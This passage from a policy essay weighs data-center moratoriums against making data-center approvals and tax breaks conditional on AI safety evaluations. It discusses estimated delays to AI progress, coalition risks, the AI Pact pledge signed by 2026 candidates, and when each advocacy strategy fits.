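The best-known estimate of the delay is by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. According to Masley, Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley doesn't give the calculation, but he says one of its assumptions is that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. Companies usually do build them elsewhere, so the real delay could be shorter.

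If every state had an equal share of new data centers, a ban in one state would block 2% of them. Two percent of a year is about 175 hours, far more than the estimated 5 or 10. The estimate therefore implies that progress depends only slightly on a single year's construction. Cutting construction by 10% would slow that year's progress by about 0.3% to 0.6%. This is plausible because existing data centers keep running during a ban, many new ones never train a frontier model, and developers also make progress by improving their methods.

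The delay would vary by state. New York has not been among the most active markets for the largest data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York’s AI Data Center Moratorium*, so its pause may cause an even shorter delay. A ban that stopped work at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trains frontier systems, could delay the company by much more than ten hours.

Multiplying by 50 gives a delay of 10 to 21 days for a one-year national ban. That is probably too low, because companies could make up for the loss of one state much more easily than the loss of all of them, and the shortage would grow each year. Some safety-minded critics of Sanders's bill guess that a one-year freeze would delay frontier AI by months. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, claim that pausing data centers is the same as pausing AI. Opponents of the bill therefore disagree about whether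 it would do too little or too much.

### Conditions under the same tests

A condition is harder to verify than a ban. It also isn't meant to slow AI development much, since the developer can train its next model while evaluators test the last one.

Conditions can also encourage developers to spread their training over smaller sites. Masley points out that this would make frontier training harder to locate than it is in a few gigantic campuses. The model clause's 100-megawatt threshold creates some pressure to spread out, as do local caps of 25 megawatts. Sanders's bill largely avoids the problem by covering any site that develops models at scale, whatever its size. The model clause could do the same by dropping its threshold and relying on its definition of a frontier model.

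A more serious danger is that a condition could split the coalition. Suppose residents and an AI safety organization have fought the one-gigawatt campus together for a year, and the builder then offers evaluations in return for the organization's support. If the organization accepts, it gets the evaluations, but the residents still have to live with the noise. They would be right to feel betrayed, and other residents' groups would hear about it.

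The organization can avoid this by never offering its support for the project. It can ask for safety terms that apply only if officials approve the campus, and refuse any deal that sacrifices the residents' terms for its own. It gives up some bargaining power, but an organization from another city probably had little to begin with.

A safety term might also help officials win approval for a project that residents would otherwise have stopped. Rozen and Holland report that the voluntary safety pact at the White House in September came with support for building more data centers. If a county board would approve the campus anyway, the term adds testing without hurting the opponents, but it could decide a close vote. A campus with real testing may still be better for AI safety than a rejection, because the developer would probably train elsewhere without the tests. It is plainly worse for the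 neighbors, though, and advocates should admit that to them.

Masley fears that a moratorium could satisfy the demand for action. Conditions carry the same risk, perhaps to a greater degree, because few people can tell a serious evaluation clause from an empty one, while anyone can see whether construction has stopped. A governor could announce AI safety terms for one campus and then tell legislators that the state no longer needs a general law. Advocates should state in advance the minimum terms they would accept, including the developer's signature and a serious penalty, and publicly criticize anything weaker. The clause could also expire once a general law imposes the same duties, so that nobody mistakes it for a substitute.

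The last objection is that officials hostile to safety work could set conditions too. If a state can make a tax exemption depend on how a developer tests its models, a later governor might try to make it depend on removing safeguards he considers political. Koopman and Frazier complain that a moratorium "rations progress through politics," and conditions would let officials do the same to individual companies.

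A narrow statute is the best protection. The legislature can list the only terms an agency may require and limit the agency to checking documents rather than judging models. The First Amendment also limits what a governor could demand about the political content of a model's output. A hostile legislature could still rewrite the statute, but it could impose its own terms even if safety advocates had never asked for any. Before supporting any agency discretion, advocates should ask whether they would trust the next governor with it.

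### The AI Pact

During the 2026 campaign, some candidates tried to combine the two causes by signing the AI Pact, a set of five promises on AI and data centers. Its founders came from a group that opposes the influence of money in politics, and they consulted AI safety groups and others. Signers promise to support mandatory safety reviews for AI models, an AI dividend for workers and a right to sue over harm that models cause. On data centers, they promise to support bans on tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use.

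The pact doesn't call for a moratorium. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, one of the founders, says it is meant as a minimum that candidates with strong ties to labor can accept, since several unions support data-center construction. By August, more than 15 candidates had signed. All were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. Osborn says that he and a committed Trump supporter at one of his town halls agreed on data centers but on little else.

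At least two signers won. Gina Hinojosa will be governor of Texas, and William Lawrence, who made opposition to local data centers central to his campaign, will represent a Michigan district in Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

The pact lists both causes, but none of the promises described here makes a data center's approval depend on testing the models inside it. The promise on tax breaks even works against attaching a condition to the sales-tax exemption. But the pact avoids splitting the coalition, since neither side has to give up its demands. Advocates could ask signers to add a compatible promise to try to attach safety terms to any tax break the legislature keeps despite their votes.

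### When each strategy is the better choice

A national moratorium makes the most sense for people who believe that frontier models are becoming too dangerous for any available test to be adequate. They need a policy that limits computing everywhere, including abroad. Until a moratorium bill can pass, it is mainly useful as a threat, and a threat works best when companies know what would end it. Sanders's bill lists clear conditions, but there are so many that companies may see no realistic way to meet them.

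State and local bans are a reasonable choice for residents who don't want the noise, the turbines or the power lines. They do little for AI safety unless they stop a campus that an AI developer needs for its next frontier model and can't quickly replace. Refusing a bargain also makes sense when the offer is worthless, such as when a builder with no tenant promises that its future tenant will use the computers responsibly.

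Advocates should first pursue direct regulation of AI developers where a legislature has the votes for it, because a developer can't avoid a general law by moving to another campus. The new Congress may be more willing to pass a law on frontier models than a moratorium, though Crowell & Moring cautions that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Conditions are the best choice when construction will probably go ahead and officials still control something the company wants. The AI developer also has to be willing to sign before it trains anything at the site. A state that is about to restart a paused tax exemption is a particularly good place to try them.

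One organization can't easily follow all these strategies at once. The builder has no reason to negotiate with a group that has promised residents to fight the campus to the end, and nobody will take a group's opposition seriously if everyone knows it will settle. Separate organizations can divide the work, with some pressing for a halt while others draft the safety clause. They should talk to each other before the hearing, because the builder will look for ways to set them against each other.
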